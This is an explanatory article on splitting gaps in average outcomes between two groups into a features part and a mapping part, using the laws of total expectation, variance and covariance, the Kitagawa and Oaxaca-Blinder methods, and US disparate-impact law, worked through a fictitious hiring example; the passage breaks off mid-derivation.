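# Splitting group gaps in outcomes with the laws of total expectation and total variance

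## What do the laws of total expectation and total variance say about two groups?

A gap decomposition divides the difference between two groups' average outcomes into parts. The groups may be women and men, or two racial groups, and the outcome may be a wage, a job offer or a university place. The groups usually also differ in other recorded characteristics, such as schooling or experience. The decomposition separates the part of the difference associated with those characteristics from the part that remains between people who share them. Demographers, labour economists, statisticians and researchers on algorithmic decisions use versions of it, often in arguments about discrimination.

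Under the law of total expectation, a population's average outcome equals the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by subgroup size. Under the law of total variance, the spread of outcomes in a population equals the average spread within its subgroups plus the spread among the subgroups' averages. A corresponding law for covariance connects these two laws to the difference between two groups.

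### Groups, features and outcomes

The group, G, is the category being compared. It is either A or B, where A has the higher average outcome. The features, X, are the recorded characteristics other than group. The outcome, Y, is the result we want to explain differences in, and the gap is A's average outcome minus B's.

The running example is a fictitious employer with 1,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The only recorded feature is whether an applicant is highly qualified, which is true of 60% of A's applicants and 40% of B's. The outcome is 1 for applicants who get a job and 0 for the rest, so the average outcome in any set of applicants is their hiring rate.

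| Group and qualification | Applicants | Hiring rate | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 300 | 70% | 210 |
| A, low | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| **A, all** | **500** | **54%** | **270** |
| B, high | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| B, low | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| **B, all** | **500** | **30%** | **150** |

The gap is 54% minus 30%, or 24 percentage points.

The hiring rates for each qualification within each group make up what will be called the outcome mapping:

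m_g(x) = E[Y | X = x, G = g]

E stands for "expectation", which means the average, and the vertical bar means "among people with". So m_A(high) = 0.7 means that the average outcome among highly qualified people in group A is 0.7. The mapping describes what happened to people, and it need not be a rule that the employer follows or even knows about.

### The average of the averages

Now leave the groups aside for a moment and sort the applicants by qualification alone. Of the 500 highly qualified applicants, 330 get jobs, so E[Y | X = high] is 0.66. Of the 500 others, 90 get jobs, so E[Y | X = low] is 0.18. Each of these numbers is a conditional expectation, an average over only those people who meet a condition. (The 66% is closer to A's 70% than to B's 60% because A supplies 300 of the 500.)

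When no particular value follows the bar, E[Y | X] is the hiring rate among everyone who has the same qualification as a randomly chosen applicant. That rate is 0.66 half the time and 0.18 half the time. Because it varies from applicant to applicant, it has its own average and variance. The online textbook section *5.1.5 Conditional Expectation (Revisited) and Conditional Variance* bases both laws on this interpretation.

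The law of total expectation is then

E[Y] = E[E[Y | X]]

In the example the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.42, which is indeed the overall hiring rate, 420 out of 1,000. The proof for features that take separate values, such as high and low, only regroups a sum:

E[E[Y | X]] = Σₓ E[Y | X = x] · P(X = x)
= Σₓ Σᵧ y · P(Y = y | X = x) · P(X = x)
= Σᵧ y · Σₓ P(Y = y, X = x)
= Σᵧ y · P(Y = y) = E[Y]

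The second line writes out the definition of a conditional average. The third uses the fact that the chance of x times the chance of y given x is the chance of both. Summing this over every x gives the chance of y. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains the result in terms of scenarios, where the overall average is the sum of the averages under each scenario, weighted by how probable the scenario is.

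For comparing groups, the more useful version is the one that holds inside a group. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets it beside the basic law:

E[Y | G] = E[E[Y | X, G] | G]

For A this gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, and for B, 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. Each group's average depends only on its outcome mapping and its mix of features, so we can split the gap into two parts.

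### The variance within and between

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance of an outcome from its average. An equivalent formula, Var(Y) = E[Y²] − (E[Y])², is easier to use in proofs. If an outcome is always 0 or 1, then Y² = Y, so a hiring rate of p gives a variance of p − p², or p(1 − p). The hiring rate among all 1,000 applicants is 0.42, so the variance is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.2436.

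A conditional variance, Var(Y | X = x), is the same calculation for only those people whose features are x. It is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244 among the highly qualified and 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476 among the rest. The law of total variance connects these figures to the overall one:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

The first term on the right is the average variance within the qualification levels, half of 0.2244 plus half of 0.1476, or 0.186. The second term is the variance of the two hiring rates, 0.66 and 0.18, around their average of 0.42. Each rate is 0.24 from the average, so this term is 0.24² = 0.0576. The two terms add up to 0.2436, which matches the total variance.

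To prove the law in general, write M for E[Y | X]. By the formula above, Var(Y | X) = E[Y² | X] − M². Average both sides over X. The law of total expectation turns the average of E[Y² | X] into E[Y²], so

E[Var(Y | X)] = E[Y²] − E[M²]

The average of M is E[Y], by the same law, so

Var(M) = E[M²] − (E[Y])²

Add the two lines and E[M²] cancels. What remains is E[Y²] − (E[Y])², the variance of Y.

The textbook section that introduced conditional expectation as a varying quantity illustrates the law of total variance with human height. For a person picked at random from the world's population, the variance of height is the average of the variances within countries plus the variance between the countries' average heights. The average weights each country by its population, as the formula requires.

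Since no variance is negative, E[Var(Y | X)] can also never exceed Var(Y). On average, then, learning someone's features reduces the uncertainty about the outcome or leaves it unchanged. The uncertainty can still rise for some people. If we sort the applicants by group instead of qualification, the variance inside A is 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.2484, slightly more than the 0.2436 for everyone. B's variance, 0.21, is low enough to keep the average below 0.2436.

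Many statisticians know the two laws by nicknames. Ding recalls that two of his graduate school professors, Carl Morris and Joe Blitzstein, called the variance formula Eve's law because the operations on its right-hand side appear in the order E, V, V, E. They then named the formula for averages Adam's law.

### Covariance, and where the gap comes in

The variance law concerns one quantity. A gap concerns two, the outcome and the group, and the tool for a pair is covariance: Cov(Y, G) = E[YG] − E[Y]E[G]. It is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. To use it here, let G be 1 for people in A and 0 for people in B. The matching law is

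Cov(Y, G) = E[Cov(Y, G | X)] + Cov(E[Y | X], E[G | X])

and its proof takes one step: go through the proof for variance again with the product YG in place of Y², and E[Y | X] · E[G | X] in place of M². (The variance law is the special case in which both quantities are Y.)

What has this to do with the gap? For any quantity and any two-valued variable, the covariance equals the variance of the two-valued variable times the difference between the two averages. *Introducing the CP-plot for Causal Inference with Observational Studies* (2026) uses this identity, together with the covariance law, to study how the effect of a treatment varies with people's chances of receiving it. Applied to groups, it reads

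Cov(Y, G) = Var(G) × (E[Y | G = 1] − E[Y | G = 0])

To check this, let p be A's share of the population. Then E[YG] is p times A's average, because YG is zero for everyone in B. Subtracting E[Y]E[G], which is p times the overall average, gives the covariance, p(1 − p) times the gap. With groups of equal size, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the covariance in the example is 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06.

The law splits that 0.06 into two terms, 0.036 and 0.024. The first is the average covariance between group and hiring among people with the same qualification. Among the highly qualified, 60% are from A, so the variance of G is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A's hiring rate is 0.10 higher than B's, so the covariance is 0.24 × 0.10 = 0.024. Among the less qualified, 40% are from A, so the variance of G is again 0.24. A's hiring rate is 0.20 higher, so the covariance is 0.048. The average of the two covariances is 0.036. The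 second term is the covariance between A's share and the hiring rate across qualification levels. It is positive because the level with the higher hiring rate also has the larger share of A. The hiring rates differ by 0.48 and A's shares differ by 0.20, so this covariance is 0.25 × 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.024. Dividing both terms by 0.25 splits the gap itself, though this is only one of several possible splits.

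### Identities, whatever the causes

All three laws are identities. They hold for every set of data in which the averages and variances exist, large or small, and they require no straight-line relationship, no bell curve and no random sample. Replace probabilities with shares of the people in a file and they hold exactly for that file. (Sampling error enters only when someone wants to draw conclusions about people outside it.)

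The laws also don't require the features to have anything to do with why people get jobs. Suppose the file also records who has a staff badge, which the employer gives to every new recruit and nobody else. If we use the badge as X, then in both groups everyone with a badge has a job and nobody without one does. The variance and covariance within each badge category are therefore zero, and the entire 0.06 moves into the term for differences between categories. This calculation is correct even though having a badge didn't get anyone a job.

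The table of hiring rates also doesn't show why the rates differ. An employer who marks down applicants from B could produce these rates. So could an employer who never learns anyone's group but relies on an interview score that is missing from the file and tends to be higher in A. Any data would satisfy the laws, so satisfying them is not evidence for one explanation over the other. Causal conclusions need further assumptions that the laws don't supply.

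### Disparity and discrimination

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, so the 24-point difference is a disparity whatever produced it. Calling it discrimination is a claim about how it came about or what is wrong with it. Disparity and discrimination can each occur without the other.

If the employer hires every highly qualified applicant and no one else, 60% of A and 40% of B get jobs, even though the rule ignores group. Suppose another employer deliberately applies different standards to the two groups. It hires 50% of applicants with high qualifications and 25% of those with low qualifications from A, compared with 70% and 20% from B. The average hiring rate is exactly 40% in both groups, but a highly qualified applicant from A still has good reason to complain, because an equally qualified applicant from B is more likely to be hired.

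This second employer practises direct discrimination: different treatment of people because of their group, with their other characteristics held fixed. The nearest category in US law is disparate treatment, which the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines by its motive, as intentional harm based on race, sex, disability or another forbidden ground. Disparate impact is the legal term for a seemingly neutral policy that causes disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group, regardless of intent. The research service's example is a stockroom that takes only workers at least six feet tall, and so excludes far more women than men. (Researchers also speak of systemic discrimination when a disparity reaches a decision through characteristics that differ between groups, for instance because of discrimination elsewhere.)

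The Supreme Court introduced disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately screened out Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal employment discrimination law, as covering practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

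Even under this doctrine, a disparity alone is not enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Court held that they had to identify the particular employment practice that caused the imbalance. Since 1991 the statute has set out three steps. First, the complaining party shows that a specific practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then answer that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact, which in the stockroom example might be providing step stools.

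According to the Congressional Research Service, federal regulations also generally require claimants to show that their group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most selected group. In the running example, the ratio is 30 to 54, or about 56%. Under the neutral rule of hiring all the highly qualified, it is 40 to 60, or about 67%. That is still below 80%, so the employer might have to justify the neutral rule too.

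An employer that tries to avoid disparate impact can commit disparate treatment. New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court found that this was disparate treatment, because the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose such a claim.

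The legal labels do not settle which of these practices are wrong or why. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, from *Fairness and Machine Learning*, avoids the labels and uses "discrimination" only for treatment that systematically disadvantages one social group relative to others. It reviews six accounts of what makes such treatment wrong, including the irrelevance of the characteristic, the decision maker's prejudice and the compounding of past injustice, and finds none of them complete. On its analysis, an employer who needs an accounting credential that is more common in one group is a harder case than an employer whose criteria serve no purpose.

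The law is unsettled too. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, argued that disparate impact should lead to liability only where a practice reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On that basis, it rejected the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, as unconstitutional. Djuric (2026) notes in *US federal* that the opinion is not binding and cannot shield employers from liability. The commission has nonetheless moved to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, and the proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

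## How is a gap in average outcomes split into two parts?

In the running example, the two groups of applicants differ in the share who are highly qualified and in the hiring rate at each level of qualification. To see how much of the 24-point gap goes with each difference, we can change one and keep the other fixed. Suppose B's applicants keep their own qualifications but get jobs at A's rates. Then 70% of the 200 highly qualified applicants get jobs, which makes 140, and 30% of the other 300 get jobs, which makes 90. B's hiring rate would be 230 out of 500, or 46%.

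That rate is a counterfactual average, an average for a situation that did not occur. It is useful because it differs from each group's actual rate in only one way. A's actual rate of 54% comes from the same hiring rates but different qualifications, so the 8 points between 54% and 46% are the features part of the gap. B's actual rate of 30% comes from the same applicants but different hiring rates, so the 16 points between 46% and 30% are the mapping part. B would gain 80 jobs from A's hiring rates and another 40 from A's mix of qualifications.

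### The derivation

The law of total expectation, applied inside each group, gives

E[Y | G = A] = E[m_A(X) | G = A]
E[Y | G = B] = E[m_B(X) | G = B]

Each actual average pairs a group's outcome mapping with that group's own features. The counterfactual average mixes the groups: E[m_A(X) | G = B] is what B's members would get, on average, under A's mapping. Subtract this quantity from the gap and add it back, and the gap becomes

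(E[m_A(X) | G = A] − E[m_A(X) | G = B]) + (E[m_A(X) | G = B] − E[m_B(X) | G = B])

The first bracket is the features part. It applies one mapping to two sets of people. The second bracket is the mapping part, and since both of its averages run over B's members, it simplifies to E[m_A(X) − m_B(X) | G = B]. In words, take each member of B, look up the average outcomes of people with the same features in A and in B, and average the differences. (A must therefore contain people with all the features that occur in B, which is the condition of overlap.)

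When the features take separate values, write p_g(x) for the share of group g that has features x. The two parts are then

features part = Σₓ m_A(x) · [p_A(x) − p_B(x)]
mapping part = Σₓ p_B(x) · [m_A(x) − m_B(x)]

In the example, A's share of highly qualified applicants is 0.2 higher than B's, and its share of less qualified applicants is 0.2 lower. The features part is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. A's hiring rate is 0.10 higher among the highly qualified, who make up 40% of B, and 0.20 higher among the less qualified, who make up 60%. The mapping part is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.16.

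Economists usually use other names for these parts. In *Decompositions*, a survey of methods economists use to study discrimination, Popli (2022) calls the features part the "explained component" or "composition effect". The mapping part is the "unexplained component" or, for wages, the "wage structure effect".

### The interaction

The calculation so far used A's mapping as the reference mapping, the one we apply to both groups to measure the features part. We could have used B's instead. At B's hiring rates, A's 300 highly qualified applicants would get 180 jobs and its other 200 would get 20, for a rate of 40%. The features part is now 40% minus 30%, or 10 points, and the mapping part is 54% minus 40%, or 14 points.

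The numbers change because highly qualified applicants have a hiring rate 40 points higher than other applicants in A but 50 points higher in B. The same difference in qualifications therefore accounts for 0.2 × 40 = 8 points using A's rates or 0.2 × 50 = 10 points using B's.

A three-part version keeps this discrepancy separate. Start from B, and write A's shares as B's shares plus a difference, and A's mapping as B's mapping plus a difference. Multiplying out gives

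gap = Σₓ m_B(x) · [p_A(x) − p_B(x)]
+ Σₓ p_B(x) · [m_A(x) − m_B(x)]
+ Σₓ [p_A(x) − p_B(x)] · [m_A(x) − m_B(x)]

The last line is the interaction. If B had A's qualifications and nothing else changed, its hiring rate would rise by 10 points. If B had A's hiring rates and nothing else changed, its overall rate would rise by 16 points. The two changes add up to 26 points, but the gap between B's 30% and A's 54% is only 24 points, so the interaction is −2 points.

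The −2 arises because the gap in hiring rates differs between the two levels. A's rate exceeds B's by 20 points at the lower level but by only 10 at the higher one. To match A's qualifications, a fifth of B's applicants would have to move from the lower level to the higher one, where they would gain 10 points less from a switch to A's hiring rates. The effect on B's average is 0.2 × (10 − 20) = −2 points.

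Any two-part split has to include the interaction in one or both parts. If A's mapping is the reference, the interaction goes into the features part, which falls from 10 to 8. If B's mapping is the reference, it goes into the mapping part, which falls from 16 to 14. Popli reports that the interaction is often small in empirical work and is hard to interpret when there are many features.

### Kitagawa and the comparison of rates

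Demographers worked on this problem before economists did. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if people of any given age are equally likely to die in both. Demographers traditionally correct for this through standardization, in which they apply each country's death rates by age to the same standard population and compare the results.

The method also works for hiring. If the standard population is all 1,000 applicants, half of whom are highly qualified, its overall hiring rate would be 50% with A's hiring rates and 35% with B's. The standardized difference is 15 percentage points, compared with 24 in the raw figures.

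Evelyn Kitagawa, a professor of sociology and demography at the University of Chicago, turned standardization into a full accounting of the difference in "Components of a Difference between Two Rates" (1955). Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate her two-component formula for a single feature. In the notation used here, it is

features part = Σₓ ½[m_A(x) + m_B(x)] · [p_A(x) − p_B(x)]
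mapping part = Σₓ ½[p_A(x) + p_B(x)] · [m_A(x) − m_B(x)]

Kitagawa averaged the two groups instead of choosing between them. The average hiring rates are 65% for the highly qualified and 20% for the rest, so the features part is 0.2 × 45 = 9 points. Each qualification level has an average share of 50%, so the mapping part is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points, the same as the standardized difference. Each part includes half of the interaction. Kitagawa also gave a three-component version that keeps the interaction separate.

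All of these two-part splits follow one pattern. For any reference mapping m*, the features part is E[m*(X) | G = A] − E[m*(X) | G = B], and the mapping part is

E[m_A(X) − m*(X) | G = A] + E[m*(X) − m_B(X) | G = B]

Setting m* to m_A or m_B makes one of these two terms zero. Setting it to the average of m_A and m_B gives Kitagawa's formula. The covariance law also fits this pattern, with m* equal to the hiring rate among all applicants with the same qualification, regardless of group. Dividing its two terms, 0.024 and 0.036, by 0.25 gives 9.6 and 14.4 points.

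| Method | Features part | Mapping part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's mapping as reference | 8 | 16 | |
| B's mapping as reference | 10 | 14 | |
| Average of the two mappings (Kitagawa) | 9 | 15 | |
| Hiring rates of all applicants together | 9.6 | 14.4 | |
| Three-part version | 10 | 16 | −2 |

Kitagawa's method needs only each group's rate and share in each category, not individual records. As Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, an organization could publish those figures and let outsiders do the calculation without revealing anyone's identity.

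Kitagawa warned against confusing the method with regression, which fits an equation to predict an outcome from other variables (quoted in an earlier version of Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023). Adding variables to a regression explains more of the outcome's variance, but adding a feature when splitting a difference between two rates can make the features part larger or smaller.

The U.S. Census Bureau's 1993 manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* illustrates the distinction with poverty. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, but if a country's racial composition hardly changes between two years, it can't account for much of the change in the poverty rate. Similarly, if A and B had the same share of highly qualified applicants, the features part would be zero, however much qualifications mattered for getting a job.

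### Oaxaca, Blinder and the linear formula

Categories become impractical when there are many features. Ten levels of schooling, 40 possible years of experience and nine regions make 3,600 combinations, and even a large survey will have few people or none in most of them. Economists instead usually assume that the outcome mapping is linear:

m_g(x) = β_g0 + β_g1 x₁ + … + β_gK x_K

Here β_g0 is a constant, and each of the other βs is a coefficient, the amount by which the predicted outcome rises when a feature rises by one unit. The analyst estimates the equation separately for each group by ordinary least squares, choosing the constant and coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. The errors then average zero in each group, so a group's average outcome equals its equation's prediction for its average features.

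With bars for averages, adding and subtracting B's average under A's equation gives

Ȳ_A − Ȳ_B = Σₖ (x̄_Ak − x̄_Bk) β_Ak + (β_A0 − β_B0) + Σₖ x̄_Bk (β_Ak − β_Bk)

The features part is the first sum, which multiplies the difference in each feature's average by A's coefficient for that feature. The rest is the mapping part, which adds the difference in constants to the sum of each feature's difference in coefficients times its average in B.

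Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience is the only feature. The hourly wage is $10 plus $1 per year of experience in A, and $9 plus $0.80 per year in B. A's members have 12 years on average and B's have 10, so the average wages are $22 and $17. The features part of the $5 gap is (12 − 10) × $1 = $2, and the mapping part is ($10 − $9) + 10 × ($1 − $0.80) = $3. As a check, B's members would earn $10 + 10 × $1 = $20 on average under A's equation, which is $2 less than A's average and $3 more than their own.

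The linear formula needs only the average of each feature, because the average of a linear function depends only on the averages of its inputs. But if A's wages rise steeply with experience at first and then level off, a straight line may misjudge what people in A with B's experience earn, making the split inaccurate. The two parts will still add up to $5, so an error in one brings an equal and opposite error in the other.

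Two economists published versions of this method in 1973. In *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, Oaxaca (1973) set out to estimate how much discrimination women workers in the United States faced on average. In *Wage Discrimination*, Blinder (1973) estimated wage equations for white men, black men and white women, then compared black men, and separately white women, with white men.

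Blinder used two kinds of wage equation. A structural equation includes features such as schooling or occupation, which may themselves result from a person's circumstances. A reduced-form equation replaces these features with the earlier characteristics that influenced them. The two kinds had very different implications for the race and sex gaps. From both, Blinder concluded that 70% of the race gap and 100% of the sex gap were "ultimately attributable to discrimination of various sorts". These percentages depend on both sets of equations, so they are not simply the mapping part of a single split.

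According to Oaxaca and Sierminska, neither economist cited Kitagawa because researchers in the two fields read little of each other's work at the time. Blinder did mention a 1968 study by Duncan, whose decomposition technique he called "almost the same as mine". Popli credits Althauser and Wigler with popularizing the approach in sociology in 1972. Economists nevertheless came to call it the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. By September 2024, Google Scholar listed more than 10,000 citations for each of the 1973 articles, compared with about 1,200 for Kitagawa's.

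For wages, the outcome is usually the natural logarithm of the wage, because a difference in logarithms corresponds to a ratio. *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca, 2009), a set of lecture notes, gives an example with full-time professors at US colleges and universities. The features include experience, seniority, highest degree, publications and teaching field. The gap in average log salaries is 0.266, which means that men's geometric average salary is about 30% higher than women's. With men's coefficients as the reference, the features part is 0.176 and the mapping part is 0.090. These correspond to differences of about 19% and 9%, which compound to about 30% (1.19 × 1.09 ≈ 1.30).

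### When the two methods coincide

Since about 2020, many researchers have spoken of a single "Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder" decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska counted 717 uses of the combined name in Google Scholar, more than 600 of them after 2020. They asked when the methods really are identical, and concluded that Kitagawa's is a special case of the regression method. For the two to coincide, they require that:

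- the outcome is binary, such as having a job or not;
- the features are categories, which the analyst codes as sets of indicator variables, each equal to 1 for people in its category and 0 for everyone else;
- the analyst estimates a linear probability model, which is an ordinary least squares regression with a 0-or-1 outcome.

The hiring example meets all three conditions. Give each applicant two indicators, "high" and "low", exactly one of which is 1, and leave out the constant. The equation for A is then

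Y = b_high · high + b_low · low + error

Only highly qualified applicants affect b_high, because it is multiplied by zero for everyone else. The average of a set of outcomes is the number with the smallest sum of squared distances from them, so b_high is A's hiring rate among the highly qualified, 210/300 = 0.7. By the same reasoning, b_low is 60/200 = 0.3. The average of the indicator "high" is the share of A's applicants who are highly qualified, 300/500 = 0.6.

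The coefficients are therefore Kitagawa's rates, and the averages of the indicators are her shares. If we put them into the linear formula, with the average of the two groups' coefficients as the reference, we get her 9 and 15 points again. Oaxaca and Sierminska use the same steps in the appendix to their 2023 version to prove the match for any number of categories. The two methods also match when the reference is either group's own rates, as long as both use the same group's rates.

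We require a binary outcome only because Kitagawa wrote about rates. If we regress wages on the same indicators, the coefficients are the average wage in each category, and the algebra is the same. The coding of the features matters more. The proof covers a single feature, but it also works for two, say qualification and region, if every combination has its own indicator. A regression that instead adds one amount for qualification and another for region forces the qualification premium to be the same in every region. In general it won't reproduce the rates in the table, and its split can differ from Kitagawa's.

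Oaxaca and Sierminska conclude that the regression method is more general, and their 2023 version objects to using the combined name for studies whose data don't meet the conditions. They are right about the formulas as Kitagawa, Oaxaca and Blinder originally wrote them. But neither derivation is more general, because both add and subtract the same counterfactual average. The methods differ in how they estimate the outcome mapping, which Kitagawa read from a table and Oaxaca and Blinder estimated by fitting a line.

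### Becker's discrimination coefficient

The algebra does not involve discrimination. Oaxaca's reason for introducing it came from the economist Gary Becker, who proposed in 1957 to measure discrimination in money. In Becker's theory, some employers have a "taste for discrimination" and will give up income to avoid employing members of a certain group. The discrimination coefficient, d, measures the strength of this taste.

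*The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women* (Oaxaca, 2007) gives the example of an employer with a discrimination coefficient of d = 0.15. If a woman's wage is $20 an hour, this employer acts as if employing her cost 1.15 × $20 = $23, where the extra $3 is a psychic cost. The employer would be indifferent between her and an equally qualified man paid $20 only if her wage fell to $20/1.15, or about $17.39. The man's wage would then be 15% higher than hers, matching the coefficient.

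The coefficient for a whole market works in the same way, except that men and women may also differ in their qualifications. Let R be the actual ratio of men's wages to women's, and R₀ the ratio that would exist without discrimination. The market coefficient D is the proportion by which R exceeds R₀, so R = R₀ × (1 + D). In logarithms,

ln R = ln R₀ + ln(1 + D)

The left-hand side is the gap in log wages. To estimate the right-hand side, Oaxaca needed a value for R₀, which nobody can observe. He assumed that without discrimination the same wage formula would apply to men and women, so any remaining difference would come from their features. If that formula is the one men already face, ln R₀ is the features part and ln(1 + D) is the mapping part. Under these assumptions, the professors' mapping part of 0.090 means a discrimination coefficient of about 9%.

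Oaxaca's *The Persistence of Male-Female Earnings Differential* applies the approach to data for 1960 and 1970. Its counterpart to ln R₀ is the difference in productivity between men and women. If men and women are perfect substitutes at work, that term is zero and the entire gap counts as discrimination.

Becker's theory also allows for discrimination by customers, so a positive D need not come from an employer's prejudice. Oaxaca gives the example of a shop whose customers will pay $115 for a product from a salesman but only $100 for the same product from a saleswoman. With a 10% commission, he earns $11.50 and she earns $10. The man earns 15% more per sale even though the employer's pay formula ignores sex. If the number of sales were the only feature, splitting these earnings would put the whole difference in the mapping part.

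Oaxaca therefore treats the mapping part as an estimate of discrimination across the whole labor market, whoever is responsible for it. Other economists call this part "unexplained", mainly because the data may omit features that affect wages.

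## How much does the split depend on the reference mapping and on overlap?

The choice of reference mapping made little difference in the running example, where the features part of the 24-point gap was 8 points with A's hiring rates and 10 points with B's, but it can matter far more. Suppose the employer hires 30% of B's applicants whatever their qualifications, while A's hiring rates stay at 70% and 30%. B's overall rate is still 30%, so the gap is still 24 points. The features part is still 8 points with A's rates as the reference, but it is zero with B's, because at those rates better qualifications don't improve anyone's chance of being hired.

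Both splits are correct. If this flat-rate employer applied A's rates to B's applicants, B's overall hiring rate would rise by 16 points and still be 8 points short of A's. If it applied B's rates to A's applicants, A's overall rate would fall by 24 points, which is the whole gap. We have no reason to prefer one calculation to the other based on the hiring rates alone.

The choice of reference mapping can even change the sign of the features part. Suppose B's hiring rates are 15% for the highly qualified and 40% for the rest, which again average 30%. The features part is still 8 points with A's rates, but with B's rates it is 0.2 × (15 − 40) = −5 points. A's better qualifications would then seem to narrow the gap, and the mapping part would be 29 points.

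Such reversals also occur in real data. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared death rates among men and women in intensive care, using measurements taken at admission, such as heart rate and temperature. They formed 139 subsets of one collection of patient records and split the gap in each subset twice, once with each sex's mapping as the reference. At least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Only 2 of the 27 reversals and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level.

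In one of the significant cases, which covered patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's. The features part was 2.1 points with the women's mapping and −0.7 points with the men's, so a doctor could conclude from the first figure that men arrive in worse condition and from the second that they don't. But the −0.7 is within sampling error of zero, so the evidence for a true reversal is weaker than the label "significant" suggests. The subsets also come from the same records, so they are not 139 independent tests. The study does show that ordinary data can produce reversals, and the invented hiring rates above show that reversals can occur without small samples or a badly fitting model. Quintero and colleagues found that many papers give only one split, often without a reason, and they recommend that analysts always publish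 both.

### Discrimination, favouritism and the pooled reference

Most other proposals mix the two groups' mappings. Write τ(x) = m_A(x) − m_B(x) for the difference in average outcome between people in A and B who share features x, and let the reference be

m*(x) = w(x) · m_A(x) + (1 − w(x)) · m_B(x)

where w(x) is a weight between 0 and 1. Substituting this into the general formula for the mapping part gives

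mapping part = E[(1 − w(X)) τ(X) | G = A] + E[w(X) τ(X) | G = B]

Flachaire and Picard (2025) show in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* that the main proposals in the literature differ only in the weight w. The reference is A's mapping when w is 1 and B's mapping when w is 0. Reimers (1983) proposed a weight of one half, and Cotton (1988) proposed A's share of the population.

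For wages, choosing a reference mapping means assuming what employers would pay if they treated the groups alike. Using A's mapping assumes that A's members already earn that wage and that employers underpay B. Using B's mapping assumes that employers pay B the competitive wage and overpay A out of favouritism, which economists call nepotism. David Neumark argued in 1988 that employers may do both, and he derived a reference mapping from Becker's theory of employers' tastes.

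The argument is short for a single type of job in which men and women are equally productive. Let v be the value of what one more worker produces. The employer will pay a man v plus t_M, the money value it places on having one more man around, and a woman v plus t_W. Either taste may be negative. Now assume that only the ratio of men to women matters to the employer, so that 10% more of each would leave it equally content. (In Słoczyński's *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions* (2018), this appears as the condition that the producer's utility is "homogeneous of degree zero" in the two kinds of labour.) The tastes must then cancel out over the workforce. With n_M men and n_W women,

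n_M · t_M + n_W · t_W = 0

and therefore

v = (n_M · wage_M + n_W · wage_W) / (n_M + n_W)

So the wage without discrimination is the average wage of everyone in that type of job. If 80 men earn $22 an hour and 20 women earn $17, that average is $21. The employer overpays each man by $1 and underpays each woman by $4.

Neumark's reference is the pooled mapping, E[Y | X], the average outcome of everyone with the same features, regardless of group. It weights A's mapping by A's share of the people with those features. Analysts usually estimate it with a single regression that leaves out the group. According to Słoczyński, the pooled mapping is the most popular alternative to using one group's mapping.

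The theory fits less well when there are many features. Each combination of schooling, experience, region and occupation then becomes a tiny labour market with its own average wage. Flachaire and Picard object that this treats workers as unable to move between markets. If workers could move freely and nobody entered or left the workforce, the reference would be Cotton's, which uses the same weights for everyone. They suspect that the most realistic reference lies between the two.

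Hiring provides a different argument for pooling, because the number of vacancies may be fixed. The employer in the running example filled 420 jobs. Applying A's hiring rates to all 1,000 applicants would require 500 jobs, and applying B's would require 350. The pooled rates, 66% for the highly qualified and 18% for the rest, would fill exactly 420, so the employer could apply them to everyone without adding or cutting jobs. This doesn't show that a fair employer would use the pooled rates, since it might also change how much qualifications count.

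### The pooled split and the law of total covariance

In the running example, the covariance law gave the pooled split of 9.6 and 14.4 points. A short derivation shows that the covariance law's split exactly equals the pooled split for any data.

Let p be A's share of the population and e(x) its share among people with features x. As before, let G be 1 for people in A and 0 for people in B. Among people with features x, the variance of G is e(x)(1 − e(x)). For a two-valued variable, covariance is variance times the difference in averages, so

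Cov(Y, G | X = x) = e(x)(1 − e(x)) · τ(x)

Write m(x) for the pooled mapping. Because E[G | X] = e(X), the law of total covariance becomes

Cov(Y, G) = E[e(X)(1 − e(X)) τ(X)] + Cov(m(X), e(X))

The left-hand side is p(1 − p) times the gap. We now need to identify the last term. Apply the same rule for two-valued variables to m(X) instead of Y:

E[m(X) | G = 1] − E[m(X) | G = 0] = Cov(m(X), G) / (p(1 − p))

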